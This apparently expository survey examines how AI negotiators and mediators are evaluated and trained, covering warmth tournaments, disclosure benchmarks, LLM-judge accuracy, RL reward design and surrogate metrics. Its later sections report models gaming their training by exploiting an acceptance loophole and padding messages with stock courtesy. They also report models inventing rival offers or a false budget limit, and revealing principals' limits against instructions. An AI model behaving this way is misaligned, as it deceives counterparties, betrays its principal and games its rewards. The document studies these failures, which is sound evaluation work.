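A mediator that leads two people to a better joint deal has done its job, whichever of them gains more. An AI that negotiates for one side owes its loyalty to that person, its principal, so a move that increases the two sides' combined gains can still be a mistake. In the jersey dispute, one of the deals with a larger total left the seller slightly worse off. An agent that steered him to that deal would score well on joint gains but would have served him badly.

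A mediator can safely be friendly and encourage openness because it has no share of its own to protect. For an agent that negotiates for one side, both warmth and disclosure carry a risk. Warmth might keep the other side negotiating, or it might only lead the agent to concede more. Sharing information might help the agent find a trade, but it might also show the other side how hard to push.

### The MIT competition

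Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied warmth in a tournament. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents, and 197 agents entered the final round. All ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so they differed only in their instructions. In each of three exercises, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. One exercise was haggling over the price of a chair, while the other two, a rental contract and a job offer, had several issues to trade. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the journal version, published in *PNAS* in June 2026, covers more than 180,000 negotiations and found the same overall advantage for warm agents.

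GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy for the other side's needs) and separately for dominance (assertiveness about one's own needs). One of the researchers rated a fifth of the instructions by hand, and the two sets of warmth ratings agreed well (0.78, where 1 is perfect). The ratings describe what people told their agents to do, so they aren't quite process scores, but agents with warmer instructions thanked their opponents much more often (a correlation of 0.67).

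Warm agents reached significantly more deals in both kinds of negotiation. When they could trade across several issues, they also earned more points for themselves and created more value for the pair. But among completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and warmth no longer had a significant effect on value creation. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they closed but created less joint value.

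MIT Sloan describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to win by ruthless tactics. Its opponents often walked away, so it struggled to claim value. Another, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving a good impression. Many entrants seem to have expected ruthlessness to work. After a practice round of haggling over the price of a table, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant on average.

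### Counting the impasses

The two results for warmth come from the same negotiations, but only one counts impasses. In the exercises with several issues, an impasse gave each side 500 points out of a possible 3,500. Suppose two agents each play 100 negotiations under that rule.

| | Warm agent | Cold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | 90 | 60 |
| Agent's average points per deal | 1,800 | 2,100 |
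| Agent's average over all 100 negotiations | 1,670 | 1,460 |
| Joint value per deal | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| Joint value averaged over all 100 negotiations | 3,610 | 2,740 |

The cold agent earns 300 points more than the warm agent if an evaluator leaves out the impasses, but 210 fewer if the evaluator counts them. The two agents' deals are equally good for the two parties combined, so the warm agent creates more value only by closing more deals, much as in the tournament.

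The evaluator should count impasses because the principal bears their consequences. But she also needs to know what an impasse is worth to that principal, and the 500 points are only a rule of the exercise. If the principal has another offer worth 1,200 points, both agents average 1,740. If his other offer is even better, he should prefer the cold agent. A landlord with a queue of applicants can accept an agent that drives some of them away, but one whose flat has stood empty for months probably can't.

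Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives to a deal, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly.

Comparing only completed deals can also make a warm agent seem to concede more than it does. Suppose both invented agents close the same 60 easy negotiations at 2,100 points each, and the warm agent also closes 30 hard ones at 1,200. Its average falls to 1,800, as in the table, although it never earned less than the cold agent against the same opponent. The lower earnings per deal in the tournament could therefore mean that warm agents conceded more, or that they closed low-value deals that colder agents lost. Comparing agents only on opponents with whom both reached a deal would help distinguish these explanations.

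The tournament also can't show that warmth caused the extra deals, because entrants chose how warm to make their agents. Entrants who wrote warm instructions may also have written more careful ones. When Jeong (2017) assigned styles at random among people haggling over an item, warm buyers paid 15% more than tough ones.

GPT-4o-mini also played every opponent, so the results show how one old model responds to warmth. Newer models may respond differently, though Zhang and colleagues thought the models in TERMS-Bench conceded too much to warm opponents. If they are right, warmth could improve the price as well as the chance of a deal.

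### The best price and a terrible impression

The agent that claimed the most value in the tournament did so by exploiting a weakness of rival models. Its opponents' ratings put it in the 4th percentile for subjective value, which ruined its overall ranking because that ranking also counted the impression an agent left. An evaluator who scored only what the principal received would have ranked it first. According to Walsh, the tactic would not work the same way on people, so even the agent's outcome score is a poor guide to how it would bargain with them.

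The overall winner reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. It ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for its opponents' subjective value. It was instructed to work out its goals, limits and likely concessions before each negotiation, and to keep that preparation from the other side. So an agent can make a very good impression on the other side while keeping its principal's information private.

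These ratings came from language models filling in the Subjective Value Inventory, and it isn't obvious that a model's rating of how well its opponent listened means anything. To check, Vaccaro and colleagues also had people negotiate with the agents. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with people's. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, they would put two randomly chosen cases in the same order about 68% of the time. That seems good enough to flag an agent that people will hate, but not to choose between two decent ones. The human data were also limited in the 2025 version of the study, which had 1,550 negotiations with 259 people, or about eight per agent. The researchers estimated that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 per agent.

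A principal should care more about the impression his AI negotiator makes if he will deal with the other side again. In *The Effect of Virtual Agent Warmth on Human-Agent Negotiation* (2019), people were more satisfied with the warmer version of a virtual negotiator and more willing to negotiate with it again.

It therefore makes sense to report the impression separately from the price. *PieArena* (2026) goes further by profiling each model's deception, arithmetic, obedience to instructions and reputation. GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students in that test, and the profiles showed differences between models that were not visible from the deals alone.

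### When disclosure counts as a fault

Someone evaluating a mediator would usually give credit when the parties reveal what matters to them. But ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League*, a competition for negotiating programs, rewards agents both for the agreement they reach and for how well they mislead the opponent about their own preferences.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what an unwelcome disclosure might cost. Four OpenAI models bargained over a house with an asking price of $240,000, each playing both sides 100 times. The buyer would pay at most $235,000, the seller would take no less than $225,000, and neither knew the other's limit. Sellers run by three of the models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini) often revealed their limit early, against their instructions. The researchers compared the results with those of people in the same exercise,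 and ran a version in which the two sides could exchange only numbers.

| Who negotiated | Median price, in conversation | Seller's share of the $10,000 range | Median price, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% | $225,000 |

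A typical GPT-4.1-mini seller ended up with $5,000 less than a typical human seller, and was no better off than if it had made no sale. But when the same model was the buyer, it captured all the available gains, so testing it only in that role would make it look like an excellent negotiator.

The disclosures may explain the low prices, but the evidence is mixed. In the numbers-only negotiations, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini sellers revealed their limits early through their offers and got the lowest prices. In the conversations, however, GPT-4.1-nano sellers often disclosed and still got the best price of the four models. The models also typically opened at $225,000 as buyers, which would have lowered the price whatever the sellers revealed.

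Shah and colleagues conclude that better models are not better negotiators. Results from four small models are weak evidence for this, and GPT-5's results in *PieArena* suggest the opposite.

### Leaks that were bugs

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi et al., 2024) also treats disclosure as a fault, in a negotiation game for six language models. In the basic version, the parties negotiate over five issues in building a sports complex. Each party has a secret score for every option and needs a minimum total. On each turn, a model reasons in private and then writes a public message, which must not contain scores. GPT-4 marked the turns that gave away private information. In the original results, GPT-4 leaked on none of its turns, Llama 2 70B on 22% and GPT-3.5 on 25%.

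Two teams at the University of Amsterdam later reran the game and found that if a model left out the markers around its public message, the software could send its entire output, including its private reasoning, to the other parties. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, fixed this and compared six models before and after the fix. In the table, a final deal is acceptable if it gives at least five of the six parties their minimum, including the two parties with vetoes.

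| Model | Leaks, original software | Leaks, corrected software | Acceptable final deals, original | Acceptable final deals, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.42% | 0% | 25% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.62% | 0% | 65% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.77% | 0.38% | 10% | 35% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.81% | 0% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.23% | 0.32% | 30% | 8% |
| Ministral 8B | 7.12% | 0% | 25% | 22% |

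The 69% for Llama 3 8B reflects a software fault rather than a disloyal or careless negotiator. The principal is no better off, since his secrets reach the other side either way, but the remedy is to repair the software rather than train the model to keep quiet.

After the fix, four of the six models reached fewer acceptable deals. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues say agreement rates fell because the parties no longer had private information to help them make deals. But Llama 3 8B, which had leaked the most, reached more acceptable deals after the fix, and the average over the six models barely changed, from 31% to 29%. Each model played only 20 games, and the researchers discarded up to 40% of a model's games after the fix because they could not extract a public message, so we can't tell from these results whether the leaks helped.

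The near-zero leakage measured after the fix may also miss some leaks, because the corrected check looks for labels that belong to the private part of the output. A public message containing "I can't accept less than 55" but none of those labels would pass, although the researchers also checked results by hand.

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, measured the two kinds of leak separately. They counted messages with formatting faults that could expose private text, and had GPT-4o mini judge whether private information had leaked.

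| Model | Formatting fault | Leak according to the judge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 43.1% | 63.08% | 39.62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 51.75% | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 31.54% | 22.69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.8% | 7.31% | 5.77% |
| Phi-4 | 0.4% | 5.38% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the first four models, between about half and four fifths of the leaks the judge found came with a formatting fault. Leaks without such a fault still appeared in about 27% of all Llama 3.1 8B's messages, so formatting bugs don't seem to explain all the leaks. The leakage rate for Qwen 2.5 7B could be 7% or 46%, depending on how a leak is defined. García and colleagues point out that the judge ignored exposed plans unless they revealed confidential scores. A plan can be just as useful to an opponent, so the judge's definition is probably too narrow for anyone who cares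 about the principal.

The game is also a poor test of whether disclosure helps or hurts a negotiator. García and colleagues gave the lead negotiator the public description of the game and had it propose a deal without hearing from anyone. Over ten runs, 90% of GPT-4o mini's proposals were acceptable, compared with 80% when six copies negotiated. The description already makes it fairly clear, for instance, that the environmental group will oppose lasting damage to wildlife. The result is somewhat uncertain, because under different instructions the lone negotiator reached only 30%, compared with 70% for the group. There is also little to gain from openness once a deal is acceptable, because 62 of the 77 acceptable deals in the basic game have no Pareto improvement. The leakage score therefore measures whether a model obeyed the secrecy rule, and a low score doesn't mean that its party got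 a better deal.

### Which disclosures deserve credit

Evaluators should mark an agent down for revealing its principal's limit, unless the principal agreed to it. In the house sale, a seller who gets exactly his limit of $225,000 is no better off than if he had kept the house, so the agent can't justify the disclosure with the usual excuse that it saved the deal.

Disclosing priorities can help when there is something to trade. Suppose the jersey seller's agent tells the buyer that her review is hurting him more than the refund would. If she then proposes a full refund, the withdrawal of both reviews and an apology from her, he gets 45.4 points, compared with 35.15 if both sides keep quiet about their priorities and split the refund. But she could exploit the disclosure by demanding a full refund, the withdrawal of his review and an apology from him in return for withdrawing hers, which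 would leave him with 30.3 points. Since he could gain 10.25 points or lose 4.85, disclosure is worth the risk if buyers cooperate at least about a third of the time.

An evaluator should therefore ask whether the disclosure was a good bet given what the agent knew, and whether the agent stopped disclosing once the other side gave nothing back. She should not mark the agent down because one buyer took advantage of its openness. As with human negotiators, openness deserves no credit when price is the only issue.

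Some information isn't the agent's to reveal, even if revealing it would help. The jersey buyer's agent might win sympathy by mentioning that her nephew is dying, but she might hate for a stranger to know. Evaluators can score whether an agent respects such limits only if they record beforehand what the principal has allowed it to share.

False disclosures should count against an agent even when they get its side a better deal. In the house sale, o4-mini made up an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano in 5%, compared with 3% for people. A lawyer may keep a client's limit secret but must still deal honestly with the other side, and it seems reasonable to hold an AI agent to the same standard.

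A mediator's score should reward drawing out each side's priorities. It can also reward learning each side's limit in private, since a mediator that knows both limits can tell whether a deal is possible. But passing one party's limit to the other without permission should count as a serious failure, because the party revealed it to someone who was supposed to be neutral.

Another score may suit a marketplace that supplies agents to both sides, as Anthropic did for its employees in Project Deal. People who often buy and sell could all gain on average if their agents shared their priorities freely, even if some lost a little on a particular deal. Someone who sells only one house has no later deal to make up for a loss, so the marketplace should ask her before her agent shares her priorities.

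## Can the scores survive judging errors and training?

An evaluator has to notice that a disclosure is false before marking an agent down for it. Evaluators increasingly leave such judgements to an LLM judge because people take too long to read thousands of transcripts. The score can be wrong if the judge misreads the conversation. It can also become misleading when developers train a model to raise it, if the model learns to do so without treating anyone better or reaching a better deal.

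### How closely judges match people

The usual way to check a judge is to have people score some of the same conversations. For *SoCRATES*, two people rated how far the parties agreed in 1,844 short exchanges from 144 mediated disputes. The researchers then calculated how well other scorers' ratings correlated with the average of those two.

| Scorer | Over the whole conversation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
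| LLM judge that rescores a topic only when the parties discuss it | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| LLM judge that rescores every topic at every turn | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Online workers without training in negotiation | 0.33 | 0.53 |

SoCRATES uses the judge in the top row. The middle row is the researchers' version of the method from *ProMediate*, which produced scores that jumped around from one exchange to the next. This is a serious fault in a measure that evaluators use to find turning points, because a random dip looks like a breakdown and the recovery looks like the mediator's doing.

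The correlation of 0.82 is slightly weaker evidence for the judge than it looks. The paper calls the two raters experts, but they were graduate students working under a researcher with training in negotiation and diplomacy. They also used the judge's five-point scale and its rule of carrying a topic's score forward when nobody mentioned the topic. The correlation shows that the judge applies these instructions much as two careful people do, but an experienced mediator might see agreement in different places. A correlation also doesn't detect constant errors, so a judge that gave every exchange one point too many could still correlate perfectly with the raters.

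The results of ProMediate's own checks look better than those in the middle row of the table. When people compared pairs of extracts, they agreed with the judge in 91% of cases about which one showed more consensus. Comparing two extracts is easier than tracking the level of agreement through a whole conversation. People confirmed only 83.5% of the attitudes that the judge had extracted from messages. The software keeps a party's attitude on a topic until that party mentions the topic again, so one mistake can distort many turns.

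People also agreed with the judge on 90% of its ratings of mediator intelligence, after the researchers grouped the ratings into low, medium and high. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge gave most messages a 4 or a 5. If people also rated nine messages in ten as high, a program that rated every message high would match them 90% of the time.

Judges seem to be worse at reading feelings. Hale and Gratch had GPT-4.1 split each message in the jersey dispute among six emotions and a neutral category, and asked online workers to do the same for 50 of the sellers' messages. The model's labels correlated with people's at 0.58 for anger, 0.44 for compassion, 0.32 for joy, 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. These figures are rough because the sample was small, and the true correlation for anger could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.74. Few sellers are likely to have been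 frightened by a dispute over a jersey, so there may have been little fear to detect.

The figure for fear still matters because the experiment's measure of negative emotion adds anger, fear and sadness together. That total fell significantly after GPT-5 stepped in. When Hale and Gratch tested the emotions separately, anger and fear showed the strongest effects, each just short of significance (p = 0.07). Part of the evidence that the AI mediator calmed people therefore comes from a label that barely matched what people saw. The label for anger is more trustworthy and also showed a drop, so the finding may well hold, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first looked.

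Hale and Gratch also chose only messages in which the model had found some emotion, so the check doesn't measure how often it missed anger that a person would have noticed. They report no such check for the trade-off labels, the basis for the claim that GPT-5 suggested far more trades than the human mediators did. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but a tendency to find more trades in longer messages could explain some of it.

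### What judging errors do to the evidence

Random judging errors make a process score look less useful than it is. Suppose that active listening, perfectly measured, would correlate at 0.30 with joint gains. If a judge's ratings correlate at 0.58 with the true ones, an evaluator should expect to find a correlation of only about 0.17 (0.30 × 0.58). If they correlate at 0.37, the expected figure falls to about 0.11. An 80% chance of detecting the correlation would require roughly 85 disputes with perfect measurement, 260 with the better judge and 640 with the worse one.

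Poor measurement may therefore explain some of the weak links between AI mediators' conduct and their results, but that is no reason to assume the true links are strong. The arithmetic also works only if the judge's errors are unrelated to the result. If a judge reads the whole transcript and rates the mediator's messages higher because the parties settled, the link will look stronger than it is.

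Changing the judge can also change the ranking. SoCRATES used Qwen3-235B to rescore the conversations that DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.86 for effectiveness and 0.79 for consensus gain, but only 0.41 for timeliness. If two judges place a drop in consensus a few turns apart, they can disagree about whether the mediator responded promptly. A second judge was useful here because DeepSeek-V3.2 had also played the disputants and was one of the eight mediators tested.

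### An agreement score that includes manners

Even an accurate judge is little help if the score combines the things an evaluator wants to compare. ProMediate uses consensus as the result that good mediation should improve, but one of the five factors it counts toward consensus is the parties' tone and willingness to compromise.

Suppose the jersey buyer and seller score 0.2 on all five factors. A mediator persuades them to be civil, raising their tone score to 0.9, but neither gives way on the refund, the reviews or the apologies. Their average rises from 0.20 to 0.34, a consensus change of 14 points. In ProMediate's experiment, competing parties moved by less than 11 points on average with either version of GPT-4.1 as mediator. So a mediator could outscore both versions by improving only the tone.

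This overlap would also distort a test of whether courtesy leads to agreement, because the agreement score already includes courtesy. The researchers saw similar trends when they scored agreement on a single dimension, which is mildly reassuring, but they illustrate this with only two negotiations. It is safer to leave tone out of the outcome score and report it separately. An evaluator who knows the parties' priorities can go further and count only the points that the final terms are worth.

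### One reward at the end or one for each message

Using a score for training is a harder test of it. In reinforcement learning, a model holds many conversations, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the ones with high rewards. A terminal reward is a single number given at the end, usually for the deal. Developers can instead reward each message, which makes a process score a training target.

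With a terminal reward, it is hard to work out which messages earned the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the jersey seller's agent opens by calling the buyer a liar. It later offers a full refund if both reviews come down and she apologises. She accepts, and the seller gets 45.4 points. The reward covers the whole conversation, so the insult receives as much credit as the offer. With more attempts, training can separate the effect of the insult from that of the offer.

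| Attempt | Opens with the insult | Offers the trade | Seller's points | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 45.4 | +5.1 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 45.4 | +5.1 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 35.15 | −5.1 |
| 4 | No | No | 35.15 | −5.1 |

The insult gains 5.1 points of credit in one attempt and loses 5.1 in another, for a net of zero, while the trade gains credit in both attempts that include it. Real conversations differ in hundreds of ways, so a model needs far more than four attempts. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) used 128 negotiations per training step for up to 104 steps, or up to about 13,300 negotiations for one model.

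Rewarding each message could make training much faster, because a judge might give the insult 0.1 and the offer 0.9 in the first conversation. But the judge would need a standard for good offers, and the model would learn that standard. A rule about concessions would have the same effect. Tabacof and Joglekar avoided rewards for individual turns because such rewards would build in the strategy that the model was supposed to find for itself.

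Adding up marks for messages also rewards an agent for sending more of them. If a judge gives 0.7 to any message that acknowledges the other side's feelings, ten sympathetic messages that settle nothing earn 7, while three excellent messages that settle the dispute earn at most 3. Averaging the marks removes the advantage of length, but if the judge marks down awkward demands, it would still favour an agent that sympathises and never makes them. SoCRATES's timeliness measure already favours mediators that talk constantly, so it would be even easier to exploit.

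Some years earlier, researchers training models to do mathematics compared rewarding correct steps with rewarding correct answers, but their comparison is a poor guide to disputes. Whether a step in a proof follows from the earlier steps doesn't depend on who reads it, and a computer can often check. In a dispute, an assurance that the seller understands how upset the buyer must be may calm one buyer and infuriate another who has heard the same thing from three call centres, so nobody can tell its effect from the wording alone.

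### What models learn from a reward for the deal

Three studies from 2026 based rewards only on how the negotiation ended or whether the negotiator broke a rule that software could check, not on style. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B to negotiate as a buyer of Amazon products. The seller was a copy of the same model, and software stopped it from selling below cost so that the buyer couldn't profit from such mistakes.

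R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Here B is the buyer's budget, P the agreed price and C the seller's cost. A buyer with a budget of $120 who pays $90 for something that cost the seller $80 earns a reward of 0.75. The reward is 0 if there is no deal, and an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

The buyer's behavior changed in four phases. Over the first 12 rounds of training, it learned to open with lower offers. Between rounds 12 and 20, it opened so low that sellers kept walking away. Conversations ran long and the average reward stalled, because the zeros from failed negotiations offset a few very good bargains. By round 30, the buyer had raised its opening offers a little and was closing more deals. It then began opening lower again, but this time it kept the sellers talking and still closed about 90% of deals.

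A process score that penalised low opening offers would have been a good guide in round 16 but a misleading one in round 60. Liu and colleagues attribute the later success to better persuasion, which is plausible because the conversations grew longer while the deal rate held steady. But the buyer faced the same seller throughout, so it may also have learned how much that particular model would concede.

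Tests against a different seller suggest that the trained buyer learned something more general. With GPT-5.4 selling, it earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was also the buyer. It closed only 75% of the deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. Most principals would still do better with the trained buyer, because GPT-5.4 comes out ahead only if each impasse costs the principal more than about 1.4 times the whole bargaining range.

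*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary chatbots negotiate poorly because developers train them to be open and agreeable in cooperative conversations. The researchers used their method, SocialRL, to train the small model Qwen3-4B in six settings, including haggling over prices, dividing items, agreeing a job contract and arranging meetings. The reward in price negotiations was the agent's share of the bargaining range, while the reward for arranging a meeting depended on how much the principal liked the chosen time compared with the best and worst times available.

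For deals over several issues, Hua and colleagues also adjusted the reward for difficulty. In the games about dividing items, for instance, they calculated the best result a player could get from an efficient deal in which neither side preferred the other's share. They made the reward rise most steeply around that benchmark, so the same number of points could earn a high reward when the parties' interests clashed and a modest one when they hardly did. An evaluator could make a similar adjustment without training anything, to avoid the problem that raw points make a negotiator look good simply for drawing easy cases.

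Training a separate version of the model for each setting raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.62, about level with GPT-5.2 (0.61) but behind GPT-5.5 (0.71). Training on outcomes alone failed in one of the price games because the untrained model rarely opened with an ambitious price. A reward given only at the end can strengthen only moves the model already makes sometimes, so the researchers had the model imitate examples before training it on outcomes.

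Training in one setting could also lower the model's score in another. After the model was trained to arrange meetings, its score fell from 0.32 to 0.17 in that price game and from 0.48 to 0.31 in the job negotiation. A buyer would want to see such a system tested on her own kind of dispute, not only on the kind its developers chose for training.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of the open-weight model Gemma 4 to negotiate as sellers over contracts with seven to ten issues. They tested these sellers against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, which they had not used in training. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model. At the lowest rate they tried, the smallest seller gained almost nothing and the largest gained 0.078 on a scale from −0.3 to 1.

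For the two larger sellers at that rate, the buyers' losses equaled about 90% of the sellers' gains and joint gains did not detectably change, so the models had mostly learned value claiming. At three times the rate, buyers' losses were about half the sellers' gains, and joint gains rose. The reward covered only the seller's own points, so any benefit to the buyer was a by-product. That reward may suit an agent for one side, but it would not discourage a mediator from helping one party by making the other worse off.

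### What an impasse is worth

Developers also have to decide how to reward a negotiation that fails, and the three teams chose differently. Liu and colleagues gave a failed negotiation the same reward as a deal at the buyer's full budget. Hua and colleagues gave zero when time ran out but kept a separate reward for walking away in settings that had one. Tabacof and Joglekar scored failure at −0.3, below the 0 for the worst possible contract, because their sellers had no alternative buyer.

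Suppose an agent has an offer worth 0.4 and thinks it could get 0.6 by holding out, at some risk of an impasse.

| Value of an impasse | Holding out pays if the risk of impasse is below |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 22% |
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.3, because the principal has another offer | 67% |

An agent that learned from the top row would be too timid for a principal in the bottom row. In the worst case, it would sign a contract worth nothing to him even though he had a better offer waiting. So the choice of how to score impasses can inflate an evaluation's average, and it can also change what a model does once developers train on those scores.

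Models have some tendency to close deals at any price even before such training. Untrained Qwen3-30B offered more than its budget in about 10% of Liu and colleagues' test negotiations, and the −1 penalty cut this to 0.1%. Software can easily enforce a budget by comparing two numbers, but it is harder to stop a mediator from rushing people into an agreement that settles little. Wei and colleagues rewarded their mediator according to an LLM's judgement of success, and noticed that some disputes ended in superficial agreements that skipped some of the parties' claims.

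### Empty courtesy, false limits and a loophole

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from the smallest of Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers, which they also trained at ten times the lowest rate. Its average score rose from 0.42 to 0.47. It gained 0.11 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the buyers in training, but nothing detectable against Claude Sonnet 5. The seller had apparently learned what worked on one family of buyers. When its negotiations failed, it had usually repeated the same refusal to concede until time ran out.

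About 53% of this seller's messages began with "I appreciate", compared with 16% before training. Some contained unfilled blanks, such as a request to mention a speciality. Training hadn't rewarded courtesy, so the change wasn't a result of learning to please a judge. An evaluator who counted appreciative remarks would still have recorded a great improvement, even though the seller had become more stubborn. Rewarding a model for a higher count would encourage even more of these remarks.

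The training software also had a loophole. A seller could attach new terms when it accepted an offer, and the software would close the deal on those terms even though the buyer had never agreed to them. For example, the jersey seller's agent could have accepted a partial refund and added that the buyer must take down the review. The test software ignored such additions, but the sellers still made them. Untrained sellers attached terms to no more than 5% of the acceptances that closed deals, while the seller trained at the highest rate attached them to 56%. That seller may have learned to exploit the loophole, but its messages had also broken down in other ways, so some of these additions could be accidents.

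An agent can also gain from false disclosure. In one negotiation that Liu and colleagues print, the trained buyer has a budget of $56 but tells the seller that it can go no higher than $30, and the seller gives in. Someone coding the transcript would record that the buyer had revealed its limit, which would raise a disclosure score. The American Bar Association's opinion allows lawyers to bluff in much this way, but the reward used in training did not cover honesty, so it gave the model no reason to limit itself to bluffs that a lawyer could defend. An evaluator running a simulation can catch false limits by comparing each disclosure with the agent's private instructions.

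Tabacof and Joglekar set four checks in advance: the deal rate should not fall, malformed messages should stay rare, negotiations should finish in time, and someone should read transcripts from every trained model. The seller trained at the highest rate failed three of them. Another seller passed all four and had the best average score in the study, yet 30% of its messages began with the same three words. In 78% of the test negotiations over a used car, it opened as if it were the buyer. The researchers found these patterns only with measures they added afterwards.

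These checks work best when developers keep them out of the training reward. If the reward depends only on the deal, a fall in honesty or a rise in stock phrases is still useful evidence that something has gone wrong. Once developers reward the model for using fewer stock phrases, it can learn to vary its wording while remaining just as stubborn.

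## How to test whether better process causes better outcomes

The seller that began more messages with "I appreciate" as it became more stubborn is a small example of a misleading surrogate measure. Medical researchers have had the same problem for decades, with worse consequences. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe a drug that was approved because it steadied a kind of irregular heartbeat associated with a higher risk of death from heart trouble. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a measure associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

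### When a score can replace the result

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can stand in for the outcome that matters. Medical researchers often turn his criteria into four conditions, as in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis. Suppose a developer changes an AI mediator and wants to judge the change by a process score. The conditions would be:

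1. The change improves the outcome, such as the share of disputes with a settlement still in force a year later.
2. The change improves the process score.
3. Disputes with higher process scores tend to have better outcomes.
4. Among disputes with the same process score, the change makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because the whole effect of the change must pass through what the score measures. If the new mediator suggests more trades but also puts more pressure on people, a count of trades will miss the effect of the pressure. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes effects that bypass the surrogate metric as common in practice.

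A process score could mislead a developer. Suppose she randomly assigns 2,000 disputes to an old mediator or a new one, and scores each mediator by how often at least one party discloses a priority.

| | Old mediator | New mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes with a disclosure | 400 | 700 |
| Lasting settlements among these | 320 (80%) | 420 (60%) |
| Disputes without a disclosure | 600 | 300 |
| Lasting settlements among these | 300 (50%) | 120 (40%) |
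| Lasting settlements overall | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) |

With either mediator, disputes that include a disclosure are more likely to end in a lasting settlement. The new mediator gets far more disclosures, but the success rate falls to 54%. Someone who had studied only the old mediator would have expected it to rise to 71%. Perhaps the new mediator gets people to disclose by badgering them, and some later resent the settlement.

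The new mediator fails the first condition and seems to fail the fourth, since success is lower both with and without a disclosure. But those two comparisons are less reliable than the overall one. The 700 disputes probably include about 300 in which the parties would have kept quiet with the old mediator, and these may have been harder to settle from the start. Random assignment makes the two groups of 1,000 comparable, but not the smaller groups that the developer picks out by what happened during the conversation. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues mention this flaw in Prentice's test. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, calls his criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

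### Predicting disputes and choosing mediators

A measure can be very good at predicting which cases will turn out well and still be useless for choosing a treatment. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, give an example from breast cancer. Patients whose tumour had disappeared by the time of surgery later had less than half the rate of relapses and similar events of other patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on how often tumours disappeared explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events, so researchers could not use the measure to tell which drug was better.

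Most of the evidence linking conduct to results in disputes helps predict which disputes will fail. For example, anger in an eBay complaint and GPT-4's rating of how badly a dispute needs a mediator are both somewhat predictive of failure. But to choose between mediators, an evaluator needs to know whether changes that raise the process score also tend to raise the success rate. She can learn that only from a series of changes where both were measured.

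Some surrogates pass this test. In a different group of breast cancer trials, a treatment's effect on survival without a recurrence explained 85% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. But a good surrogate can become less reliable. In advanced bowel cancer, the equivalent figure for one surrogate was 98% when patients had few other drugs available, and 46% in a later analysis covering more recent trials. A process score that worked for mediators built on GPT-4o might similarly stop working for later mediators.

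Buyse and colleagues also point out that doctors react to the surrogate. If they give stronger drugs to patients whose tumours haven't disappeared, a weak first treatment may look as good as a strong one. A court that transferred badly scored conversations to a human mediator would have the same problem, because the mediator would resolve some of the disputes that the AI had handled poorly.

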